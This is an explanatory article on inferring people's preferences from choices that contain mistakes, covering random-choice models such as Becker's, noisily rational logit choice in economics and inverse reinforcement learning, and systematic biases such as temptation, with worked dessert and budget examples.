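# Treating human mistakes as random noise when inferring preferences

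## Inferring what people want from what they do

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists rely on it to judge whether a tax or a pension rule leaves people better off, and engineers rely on it to build recommender systems, route planners and chatbots. Both groups can observe people's choices but not the wants behind them. People also make mistakes by their own standards, so anyone who infers wants from behaviour has to assume something about those mistakes. A long tradition treats them as random noise. Other researchers measure how inconsistent a person's choices are, or model a particular bias, and these methods can give different answers about the same person.

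Suppose a woman on a diet can have cake or fruit for dessert each evening, and she chooses cake on eight evenings out of ten. She may prefer cake and have eaten fruit twice for a change. In that case, someone who wants to help her should keep cake in the house and stop nagging her.

Or she may slip at random, taking whichever plate is nearer, and have eaten cake on eight evenings by luck. Someone who chose by tossing a fair coin every evening would eat cake eight times or more in about one ten-day stretch out of eighteen. An adviser who believes her slips are random should wait to draw conclusions about her tastes, collect more days, and perhaps get her to slow down and look at both plates.

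Or she may want fruit, plan every morning to eat it, and give in to temptation when the cake is in front of her. In that case, she would be glad if someone kept the cake out of the house. Watching her for another thousand days would only show the same pattern.

All of these explanations fit the same ten dessert choices. A shopping assistant that restocks her fridge based on her past choices helps her if she likes cake best, but works against her if she is struggling with temptation.

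Giving in to temptation is not always a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes a person who takes candy when offered candy or an apple, but would be happier if the apple were the only option. This person finds it unpleasant to have candy within reach, and more unpleasant to resist it than to eat it, so eating it is the best choice once it is there. The person may also never ask anyone to take the candy away, if asking feels like admitting weakness.

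### Wants, mistakes and the rule that joins them

A preference is a comparison in which a person ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as an evaluation that belongs to somebody, so "she prefers fruit" is a different claim from "fruit is better for her". Suppose her comparisons are complete (for any two desserts, she ranks one higher or calls them level) and transitive (if she ranks cake above fruit and fruit above yoghurt, she ranks cake above yoghurt). Then an analyst can give every dessert on a finite list a number, with higher numbers for the desserts she prefers. Economists call this number utility and machine-learning researchers call it reward. It represents how much she wants the outcome, and need not measure pleasure or money. Only the order of the numbers matters for choices between outcomes that are certain. The gaps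 between them also matter when the options are risky or her choices are noisy.

An optimal choice is the available option with the highest utility for the person choosing. Any other choice is a mistake, whether or not a nutritionist would approve of it. Random errors, such as picking up a plate because it happens to be nearer, have no consistent direction and average out over many choices. A systematic bias, such as giving in whenever cake is in view, recurs in the same direction, so more data don't remove it and instead make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

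Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, apply the distinction to retirement savings. If each saver's choice equals the best choice plus noise with a mean near zero, the average choice is a fair guide to what savers typically want, though it hides the differences between them. If the mean error is not near zero, the average choice is misleading too. Their example is workers putting retirement money into their employer's own stock, which workers in surveys rate on average as less risky than a diversified fund. When many savers share a mistake like this, averaging their choices does not cancel it out.

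Many mistakes come from limited knowledge, attention, memory or planning time rather than from weakness of will. Choice under these limits is called bounded rationality. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) traces forgetfulness, short-sighted planning and false beliefs to limited cognitive capacity. A dieter who wrongly thinks a cake is sugar-free chooses sensibly given what she believes, but an observer who assumes she knows the recipe will misread her preferences. Such limits can produce random and systematic errors at once. Beshears and colleagues point out that complicated financial products add noise to choices because buyers misjudge what the products are worth, and also bias choices because people tend to avoid complicated options.

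An error model is an assumption about how what a person does, mistakes included, relates to what the person wants. Each story about the dieter contains one. "She always takes what she likes best" is also an error model, one that assumes she makes no mistakes.

### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

The older method comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to states of mind. On this definition, a person who takes X when Y is available reveals that they rank X at least as high as Y. Most economists continued to refer to states of mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they still infer preferences from choices and call them revealed preferences. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which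 represent the person's actual interests. Economists who analyze policy nearly always assume that the two are identical.

Machine-learning researchers came to the problem from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to specify that reward, which is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but not for scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the analyst starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL alongside its counterpart in economics and show that the two fields arrived at similar mathematics independently. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps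 trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Both fields describe the person as acting in a Markov decision process, which has a handful of parts. A state is everything about the present situation that bears on what comes next; for the dieter, what is in the fridge, how hungry she is and what she weighs. In each state she has some actions, such as eating the cake or eating the fruit. Each action leads to new states with certain probabilities, and those depend only on the present state and the action ("Markov" refers to this). Each action in each state also brings a reward. Finally, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later, so that a stream of rewards is worth

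r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

An analyst can learn a person's policy by watching them long enough. To infer the reward function from that policy, the analyst also needs to know what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. This is the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π, and the analyst can observe only π. A perfectly rational planner returns the optimal policy for R, while a tempted dieter's planner returns a policy of eating cake on most evenings, even if R ranks fruit higher.

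A system could simply copy π without inferring R or p. Plenty of software does this, under the name of imitation learning, and it needs no model of human mistakes. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano objects that a perfect copy performs only as well as the human. To make better decisions than people, a system must keep some parts of their behaviour and discard others, and only the error model determines which. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

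### Three ways to treat mistakes

The oldest and simplest approach treats mistakes as random. In 1962, Gary Becker modeled an extreme case in which households choose entirely by chance. The noisily rational model, now common in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is a milder version in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. An analyst who uses it assumes that, once utilities are accounted for, errors don't systematically favor any option. Under that assumption, the analyst would conclude that a dieter most likes the food she eats most often.

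In the economists' version, Rawat and Rust explain, choices that are optimal every time look random from outside because the person knows things the analyst does not. For example, the dieter may have skipped lunch on the days she chose cake. Both interpretations can give the same choice probabilities, but under one she made mistakes on the two fruit evenings, while under the other she chose correctly on all ten.

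Economists who work with spending records often ask only whether any utility function could have produced the choices. In the simplest test, a person who chooses X over Y on one occasion should not choose Y over X on another. Applied strictly, the dieter fails this test unless she finds cake and fruit equally good. Dropping two of her ten evenings would make her choices consistent, and the number dropped is a crude measure of how far she is from consistency. For spending, the corresponding condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), and the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how nearly a shopper meets it on a scale from 0 to 1. The economist Dembo extends the same logic by using a classifier to flag the particular choices that look like errors, so that the analyst can infer preferences from the rest.

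This method doesn't require specifying what form mistakes take, but it does assume that tastes stay the same from one observation to the next and that the options offered convey no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the second assumption, in which a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor's choices are sensible even though they count as inconsistent. Consistent choices can also be mistakes, as when a dieter gives in to temptation on all ten evenings.

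The remaining approach is to model the specific mechanism behind the mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the wait grows, then more slowly. In the paper's illustration, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow therefore compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person compares about 3.2 with about 3.4 and prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives. A curve of this shape would explain why someone plans in the morning to eat fruit and then eats cake at night. An analyst who includes the curve in a model of how the person plans can infer that they want something they seldom choose.

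Other models explain mistakes differently. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) contrasts the usual rational actor, who has stable rewards and makes optimal plans, with a model in which a fast, automatic system and a slower one jointly produce each decision. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) starts from beliefs. Suppose a person who has seen six heads in a row bets on tails, even though that bet has a lower probability of paying off. If how much the person values money doesn't depend on the coin, the bet reveals a false belief that tails is due. After another six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. An analyst who knows about the false belief can infer that the person prefers blueberries, because someone who thinks tails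 is likelier would assign their favourite to tails.

Modelling a systematic error works as long as the analyst has picked the right mechanism. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) lists IRL methods for short-sightedness, attitudes to risk and wrong ideas about how the world responds to one's actions. It warns that choosing among them is a big assumption, with no limit on how badly the inference can go if the choice is wrong. This problem is called misspecification, meaning that the error model differs from how the person really chooses. Treating mistakes as random noise is just as vulnerable to it. The most common models in IRL are optimal choice and two kinds of noisy choice, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says the true relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them.

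### No record of the true preferences

All this matters more because analysts cannot check their answers. A programmer who trains software to recognise cats can test it on labelled photographs, but nobody has observed a real person's true reward function to test inferred preferences against. In an essay on IRL, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argue that predicting behaviour well is a poor substitute for such a test. Machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but very different accounts of what lies behind an action can predict it about equally well. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict that this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

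An obvious remedy is to ask people what they want, but economists have traditionally rejected this, arguing that people have nothing at stake when they answer. Beshears and colleagues would give some weight to self-reports, to the choices of experienced or well-informed people, and to choices made without a default option, though they consider none of these ideal.

Each kind of study uses a different stand-in for people's true preferences. Theorists assume a utility function and an error model and derive what follows, which gives certainty about an imaginary person. Their work comes first here, starting with purely random choice, then choice that is noisy but better on average, and finally identification, the question of whether even unlimited data would single out one answer. Studies of spending data come next. They look at real purchases and use consistency as the stand-in.

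In laboratory studies of choice, the experimenter controls the options and the stakes, and can ask a person the same question twice to see whether the answer changes. Simulations allow a direct check, since the programmer writes both the reward function and the bias into an artificial agent and can compare them with what the inference recovers, though the agent is not a person. Experiments with people allow some of the same checking, either by assigning participants a goal or by asking them what somebody else wants. Evans and colleagues asked participants what somebody else wanted, on the assumption that people are good at judging this in familiar situations. When people rate language models, they choose which of two answers is better, and the available checks are mostly more judgments of the same kind, from the same rater on another day or from somebody else.

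## Theory: what follows if people choose at random

The most extreme error model assumes that people's wants have no effect on their choices. If households chose their purchases at random, those purchases would carry no information about their tastes. Yet the total bought by many such households would respond to prices much as the purchases of sensible shoppers do. Gary Becker explains why in *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish version of his 1962 article *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*.

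People tend to buy less of a good when its price rises, partly because they can afford less overall. To remove this effect, economists imagine a compensated price rise, in which people also receive just enough extra income to afford what they bought before. Someone who maximises utility will not buy more of the good after such a rise. Becker calls this the fundamental theorem of the traditional theory. He writes that studies of whole markets almost always agreed with it, but adds in a footnote that researchers often left contrary results unpublished or altered them until more reasonable ones emerged. Few researchers had studied the demand of single households.

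### Households that roll dice

Becker's impulsive household chooses at random, without consulting preferences or a utility function. To rule out any maximising, Becker gives every option the same chance of being chosen.

Suppose a household has an income of 100 and can buy two goods, X and Y, that cost 1 each. It can buy 100 of X, 100 of Y, or any mixture that adds up to 100. On a graph, these mixtures form a straight line called the budget line. If the household is equally likely to pick any point on it, its average purchase is the midpoint, 50 of X and 50 of Y. For an income M and prices P and Q, the midpoint is M/(2P) of X and M/(2Q) of Y.

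Now suppose the price of X doubles. The old average basket would cost 150, so we raise the household's income to 150 so that it can still afford that basket. The household can now buy at most 75 of X or 150 of Y, and the new midpoint is 37.5 of X and 75 of Y. Average purchases of X have fallen by a quarter, although nobody considered the price. The change removed the baskets with the most X and added baskets with more Y, so a random pick now contains less X on average.

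Becker also considers households that waste money or let food rot, and so may end up anywhere on or below the budget line. Their average consumption of each good is a third of the most they could afford, instead of half. In the example, this average moves from about 33 of each good to 25 of X and 50 of Y, again away from the good that became more expensive.

These results describe averages, and individual households can behave differently. In the worked example, three households in eight would buy more X after its price doubled. The average purchase of ten households would rise about one time in seven, and that of fifty households less than one time in a hundred. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, shows the same thing with random numbers in a spreadsheet. He gave simulated shoppers an income of 100 and tried prices of 1, 2 and 4 for X. Of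 the fourteen shoppers he lists, eight bought less X at a lower price in one of his comparisons. The average for his whole sample still fell as the price rose, from about 43 to 23 to 15.

### Households that repeat themselves

The other household in Becker's article is inert, meaning that it buys exactly what it bought before for as long as it can afford to. Its inertia is a systematic bias rather than a random error.

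Suppose inert households start out spread evenly along the first budget line. A basket with x units of X and 100 − x of Y used to cost 100, and after the price of X doubles it costs 100 + x. A household with 150 to spend can therefore keep its basket only if the basket has at most 50 units of X. Half of the households meet this condition and keep buying the same basket, while the rest have to change.

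Before the price rise, that second half bought 75 of X on average, and 75 is now the most anyone can buy. Average purchases of X must therefore fall unless every one of these households spends its whole income on X. The average across all households drops from 50 to about 31 if these households choose random points on the new budget line, but only to about 47 if they keep as much X as they can and give up Y.

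Becker does not claim that this always works. If the price of X rises by only 10 per cent and income rises to 105, the households that have to change could now buy up to about 95 of X. They bought 75 on average before, so they could in principle buy more. He thinks this unlikely, because they were already buying a lot of X and their options have shifted away from it. He calculates that if they move to the middle of the new budget line on average, total purchases of X fall by about 30 per cent. This is a very strong response to a 10 per cent price rise, even though households change their purchases only when they have to.

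Becker places other households between these extremes, with choices that depend partly on the past and partly on chance. Since demand tends to slope down in both extreme cases, it tends to slope down for any weighted average of them. In a 1963 comment on the article, John Chant objected that impulse and inertia are not opposite ends of one scale, and that Becker had therefore covered fewer kinds of irrationality than he claimed. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) mentions the objection in a note but still builds on Becker's result.

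### What Becker claimed

Becker concludes that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Sundstrom 2014, *Gary Becker, RIP*). He compares this to physics, where a large body moves smoothly although its molecules move erratically. He blames much of the quarrel over rationality on people who confused households with markets. Some economists inferred from orderly markets that households must be rational, while their critics rejected theories of orderly markets because households behave erratically.

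Becker also says that he is defending the theorems of economics, not the rationality of individuals. Economists often cited downward-sloping market demand as evidence that households behave as if they were rational, but he points out that it is equally good evidence that they behave as if they were irrational. Telling the two apart requires some other kind of evidence, which he thought economists had put too little effort into collecting.

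Becker's impulsive households correspond to the limit of the noisily rational model where utility has no influence on choice. They have no preferences for chance to disturb, unlike people who know what they want and sometimes make mistakes. Economists had been combining preferences with probability since the 1930s. *Probabilising the consumer* reports that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen defined a probabilistic kind of preference in 1936.

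### Inferring tastes from people who have none

In another footnote, Becker remarks that impulsive firms would buy their inputs exactly as profit-maximising firms do under the Cobb–Douglas production function, which economists much admired at the time. Peck's *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (2006) gives a short proof of the corresponding result for households, and it covers far more than the uniformly random choices Becker considered.

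A Cobb–Douglas utility function for two goods has the form

U = x^w · y^(1−w)

where x and y are the amounts of the two goods and w is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much weight the person puts on X. The person does best when an extra dollar would add the same amount of utility whichever good it went on. An extra dollar of X adds wU/(P·x), and an extra dollar of Y adds (1 − w)U/(Q·y). Setting these equal shows that the person divides their spending between X and Y in the proportion w to 1 − w, so that

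x = wM/P and y = (1 − w)M/Q

A Cobb–Douglas maximiser with w = 0.3 therefore spends 30 per cent of their income on X, whatever the prices and however large that income is.

Now take a household with no utility function that spends a random fraction s of its income on X and the rest on Y. It buys sM/P of X. If s̄ is the average of s over many households, their average purchases are

x = s̄M/P and y = (1 − s̄)M/Q

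These are the maximiser's formulas with s̄ in place of w. The distribution of s can have any shape, as long as its average lies strictly between 0 and 1. For example, every household might spend close to 30 per cent on X, or three in ten might spend everything on it and the others nothing. Becker's impulsive households are equally likely to choose any fraction, so for them s̄ = ½.

The result holds only if the distribution of s stays the same when prices or incomes change. Inert households violate this condition, so the proof doesn't cover them, though it does cover households that choose at random. For example, if an inert household keeps buying 40 of X and 60 of Y after the price of X doubles, the share of its spending that goes to X rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

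An analyst who saw only the averages from the worked example would conclude that the typical household has a Cobb–Douglas utility function with w = ½. This function would correctly predict average purchases at any other prices. Suppose the government then asks how much to pay people to make up for a tax that doubles the price of X. According to the fitted function, an income of about 141 would leave the typical household as well off as before, and 150 would leave it better off. The 141 appears to measure what people want, but it can't, because these households chose at random and had no particular preferences.

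An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and take real, strongly held tastes for random choice. Suppose three people in ten love X and have no use for Y, and the other seven have the reverse tastes. Their average purchases follow the same formula with s̄ = 0.3, so an analyst who sees only averages cannot tell whether people are choosing at random or have different tastes. Peck notes that his proof has the same form as earlier work by Werner Hildenbrand, who studied average demand in a large population of people who differ from each other.

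Engel's law rules out one version of random choice, but it does not show that households maximise utility. According to the law, which Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer list among the facts that a theory of demand ought to explain, the fraction of income spent on food falls as income rises. Becker's simplest model wrongly predicts that rich and poor households spend the same fraction on average, because its random shares do not depend on income. The model can easily be repaired by assuming that households first buy a fixed minimum of food and then divide the remaining money at random. They would then also spend a smaller fraction on food as they grew richer.

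*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) calls Becker's article brilliant and argues that it undermines welfare economics, which judges whether people are better or worse off. Welfare economists infer people's wellbeing from market prices and quantities, which works only if choices reflect what people value. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer give the textbook example of a buyer who would pay up to $5,000 for a car and a seller who would accept $4,000. If they agree on $4,500, each gains $500. A buyer who picked the car by rolling dice has no such upper limit, so nobody can say that the buyer gained anything.

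Sundstrom makes a similar point about the phrase "quite rational". A market of random shoppers is rational in the sense that demand slopes down, but it need not be efficient. A market is efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off, and this requires individuals who choose what is best for them.

### Where do the prices come from?

Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in the same journal in August 1962. Kirzner belonged to the Austrian school, which explains markets through the knowledge and plans of the people in them. As Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer tell it, he accepted that random or habitual shoppers would respond to a change in price as Becker described, but objected that Becker had not explained the prices themselves. In Kirzner's view, prices move towards the right level because people whose plans fail learn and make better plans. For example, a baker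 who sells out by ten in the morning raises the price of bread, and one with stale loaves at closing time lowers it. Bakers who set prices at random or out of habit would not make these corrections.

Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, objects more bluntly that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because his consumers take prices as given and somebody else has to set them, presumably a firm that notices changes and responds sensibly. Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet, who reprinted the whole exchange in their 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), summarise Kirzner's objection as being that Becker had implicitly assumed there are people who pursue objectives.

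Becker published a two-page reply in February 1963, alongside a rejoinder from Kirzner. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Becker did not acknowledge in his reply the problem of where prices come from. The two men also meant different things by rationality. Becker meant consistently maximising a well-ordered function, such as utility or profit. Langlois (1985) explains in *Knowledge and Rationality in the Austrian School* that Kirzner later extended rationality to include noticing opportunities that nobody had seen before. Langlois doubts that even this would guarantee well-coordinated markets, since entrepreneurs can misjudge an opportunity and lose money.

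Later experiments suggest that the rules of a market can produce some of the effects that Kirzner attributed to people's plans. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs trade in an auction where buyers and sellers both name prices. The programs chose their bids and offers at random, except that buyers could not bid more than an item was worth to them and sellers could not ask less than it had cost them. After a few rounds, prices came close to the level economic theory predicts, much as they do when people trade. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think results like this remove Kirzner's objection. They only weaken it, because Gode and Sunder built each trader's values into the limits on bids and offers. Their traders chose at random among deals that would not leave them worse off, whereas Becker's impulsive households choose at random among everything they can afford.

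Kirzner's objection is important for explaining a whole market, but less so for inferring preferences from shopping records, because the records already include the prices. An analyst still can't tell from average demand whether the shoppers had preferences, no matter who set the prices or why.

### The "as if" defence

Economists have long known that people do not calculate utilities when they shop. The usual defence of utility maximisation is that people behave as if they did. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version in 1953, when he argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. On this view, utility maximisation is a good assumption because it correctly predicts patterns such as downward-sloping demand.

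Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use Friedman's test against the assumption it was supposed to protect, rationality. An economist could assume that all shoppers have red hair and still predict that demand slopes down, but nobody does, because the prediction works just as well without that assumption. They argue that after Becker, the rationality assumption is unnecessary too, because a weaker one, that people cannot spend more than they have, gives the same prediction. *Of Microfoundations* makes the point by jokingly asking why economists don't also assume that utility is purple.

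Peck is less worried about this, because most economists want to know about averages, such as how far cigarette sales will fall if the price rises by 10 per cent. Utility maximisation is a convenient way to summarise and predict those averages, and a few shoppers who contradict themselves do no harm. This is reasonable for forecasting tax revenue. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the tax makes smokers better or worse off by their own standards, because they need the utility function itself to be right, not just its forecasts.

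Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, survey six laboratory experiments on consumer demand that used Becker's model of random choice as the rival hypothesis to utility maximisation. They conclude that the "as if" defence is weak in several senses and has had a bad influence on how economists design experiments.

Becker's argument implies that an experiment cannot support either hypothesis if it only raises a price and checks whether average purchases fall, because both hypotheses predict the same result. Giving the same person several budgets and checking whether their choices contradict each other is more informative. In the worked example, one dice-roller in six would choose basket A when B was affordable and then, after a single price change, choose B when A was affordable. Testing more budgets would reveal more of these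 contradictions. Economists who score the consistency of real shoppers therefore use random choice as a benchmark.

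## Theory: choices that are noisy but better on average

Few shoppers roll dice, and few always pick what they like best. The noisily rational model describes the people in between. If a person has n options with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / [exp(βu₁) + exp(βu₂) + … + exp(βuₙ)]

where exp(x) means e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly utility affects choice. Economists call this the logit formula, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax or Boltzmann-rational choice.

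Suppose cake is worth 1 to the dieter and fruit is worth 0. At β = 0 she eats cake half the time, like one of Becker's impulsive households. She eats it 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 2 and 99 per cent at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the share approaches 100 per cent. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that, in that limit, options tied for best are chosen equally often.

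The odds of choosing one option over another are exp(β × the gap in utility), so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. At β = 1, for every 100 times a person picks the best option, they pick an option worth 1 less about 37 times and one worth 3 less about 5 times.

### Luce's odds and McFadden's errors

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from an assumption about odds. Suppose someone picks cake twice as often as fruit when those are the only options. Luce assumed that cake remains twice as likely as fruit when yoghurt is added. We can then give fruit a weight of 1, cake a weight of 2, and yoghurt a weight equal to its probability divided by fruit's. The probability of choosing each dessert is then its share of the total weight. Any positive weight can be written as exp(βu) for some utility u, which gives the noisily rational formula.

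In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled how a person chooses between options. In his model, each option gets a score equal to its utility plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the highest score. Thurstone used errors that follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains that the model works well for two options, but that the calculations for more than four were impractical at the time.

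The economist Daniel McFadden joined the two approaches. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak to find a practical way of estimating such models. If the errors are independent and all follow the same distribution, the model produces Luce's formula only when that distribution is the one now usually called the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution. A Gumbel error is below x with probability

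exp(−exp(−βx))

Its typical size is proportional to 1/β, so a high β means small errors.

This works because each score can be converted into a waiting time, exp(−β × score), so that the highest score becomes the shortest wait. With Gumbel errors, these waits behave like those for alarm clocks that ring independently at random moments, with clock i ringing exp(βuᵢ) times an hour on average. Three times out of four, a clock that averages three rings an hour will ring before one that averages one. In general, a clock's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the noisily rational formula.

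Researchers choose Gumbel errors mainly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive, but say it replaces a lot of computation with a short formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that utilities with random errors offer other plausible models of noisy choice, which market researchers use widely.

McFadden also notes that one person who draws new errors at every choice is mathematically equivalent to a crowd of people with different but fixed tastes. The same ambiguity arose with Becker's households.

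### Entropy and the cost of thinking

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought a different justification to IRL, based on what the analyst knows. Suppose a café sells fruit, yoghurt and cake with 0, 1 and 2 spoonfuls of added sugar. A customer who eats one dessert a day averages 10 spoonfuls a week. Three cakes and four yoghurts would add up to 10, as would five cakes and two fruits. Each of these patterns leaves out one dessert, but the sugar total gives the analyst no reason to rule any dessert out.

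An analyst who wants to assume as little as possible can choose the pattern with the highest entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Here each p is the probability of an option. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and highest when every option is equally likely. Among patterns that average 10 spoonfuls a week, the one with the highest entropy is one fruit, two yoghurts and four cakes. Each extra spoonful doubles a dessert's probability, so this is the noisily rational formula with βu rising by log 2, or about 0.69, per spoonful.

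The same reasoning works with several features at once, such as sugar, price and size. Each feature gets a weight, and the analyst interprets the weights as rewards, which is a further assumption. The method would give sugar the same weight if a vending machine dispensed desserts at random in these proportions. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues' method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data held back for testing, but this doesn't show that the weights measure what drivers want.

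Another justification assumes that choosing well takes effort. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to Ortega and Braun, who in 2013 modelled a person weighing better choices against the energy needed to work out which choices are better. The person starts with a tendency qᵢ to pick each option and adjusts it to a new probability pᵢ. Adding up over the options, the person maximises

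Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/β) Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where the first sum is the average utility of the choice and the second is the cost of moving away from the starting tendencies. The best probabilities are proportional to qᵢ × exp(βuᵢ). If the person starts out indifferent, all the q's are equal and this is the noisily rational formula.

Take the dieter who values cake at 1 and fruit at 0, with β = 1. Tossing a coin takes no effort and gives her 0.5 on average. Always choosing cake gives her 1 but takes 0.69 in effort, leaving 0.31. Choosing cake 73 per cent of the time gives her 0.73 and takes 0.11 in effort, leaving 0.62, which is the best she can do.

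But her choices also depend on her starting tendencies. Suppose she is four times as likely to reach for cake as for fruit before she thinks about it, and fruit is worth 1 more to her. At β = 1 she will still eat cake about 60 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes that she starts out indifferent will therefore wrongly infer that she prefers cake.

Rawat and Rust describe a related 2015 result by the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which a person first decides how much to learn about the options and then chooses. If entropy measures the cost of information, the best strategy again leads to logit probabilities. The result covers a single choice, and extending it to a series would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

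These justifications lead to the same formula but can call for different advice. Suppose again that cake is worth 1, fruit is worth 0 and β = 1. If the dieter eats fruit by mistake, her evenings are worth 0.73 on average, and she would be better off with only cake in the house, which is worth 1. If she eats fruit for good reasons that the analyst can't see, as economists usually assume, her evenings are worth

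(1/β) log[exp(βu₁) + exp(βu₂)] = 1.31

on average, because she gets fruit on exactly the evenings when it suits her better. Removing the fruit would now make her worse off by 0.31 an evening.

### The dieter's ten evenings

The analyst uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. To update the odds of one hypothesis about a person's preferences against another, the analyst multiplies them by how many times more probable the observed choices are under the first hypothesis than under the second.

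Suppose the analyst thinks cake is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less to the dieter than fruit, and considers no other possibilities. At β = 1, she eats cake on a given evening with probability 0.73 if she prefers cake and 0.27 if she prefers fruit. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.7, so each cake evening multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by e, and each fruit evening divides them by e. After eight cake evenings and two fruit evenings, the odds that she prefers cake are e⁶, or about 403 to 1.

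| β | Chance of eating the dessert she prefers | Odds that she prefers cake after ten evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 20 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 403 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | about 163,000 to 1 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes each evening's choice weaker evidence and cuts the odds to about 20 to 1 in favour of cake. Cake remains the likelier favourite at any positive value of β.

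This confidence comes partly from the analyst considering only two possible gaps in utility. If the analyst instead starts by treating every probability of eating cake between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the odds that cake is her favourite are about 30 to 1.

Now suppose fruit is worth 1 more to the dieter than cake, but seeing cake adds 2 to its pull. At β = 1 she eats cake 73 per cent of the time, as she would if she preferred it by 1. An analyst who treats her lapses as random errors will conclude that she prefers cake, and more data will make the analyst surer of this mistake. Ten more evenings like the first ten would raise the odds to about 163,000 to 1, and after a hundred evenings in the same proportion they would be about 10²⁶ to 1. Adding temptation as a third hypothesis would stop the analyst from becoming so sure, because it fits the choices as well as a preference for cake does.

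The calculation relies on several assumptions about her errors. One is that she most often chooses what she wants most, which is false if she usually gives in to temptation. Another is that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This is plausible for a dieter with a dangerous nut allergy, who will check a cake carefully. It is less plausible for complicated financial products, where even a serious mistake is easy to make.

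The analyst also assumes that errors on different evenings are independent. If the dieter's moods last two evenings at a time, her ten evenings might amount to only five independent choices, four for cake and one for fruit. The odds would then be e³, the same 20 to 1 that came from halving β.

### What unlimited data would reveal

Suppose the model is right and the analyst watches the dieter for years. She eats cake on 80 per cent of evenings, so the odds of cake against fruit are 4 to 1. Taking logarithms,

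β × (utility of cake − utility of fruit) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

We can infer only the product of β and the utility gap from her choices. A gap of 1.39 with β = 1 leads to the same behaviour as a gap of 2.77 with β = 0.5, and adding 100 to both utilities has no effect on it. Analysts therefore usually set β to 1. Bierlaire warns that β still exists even though analysts cannot estimate it from the data.

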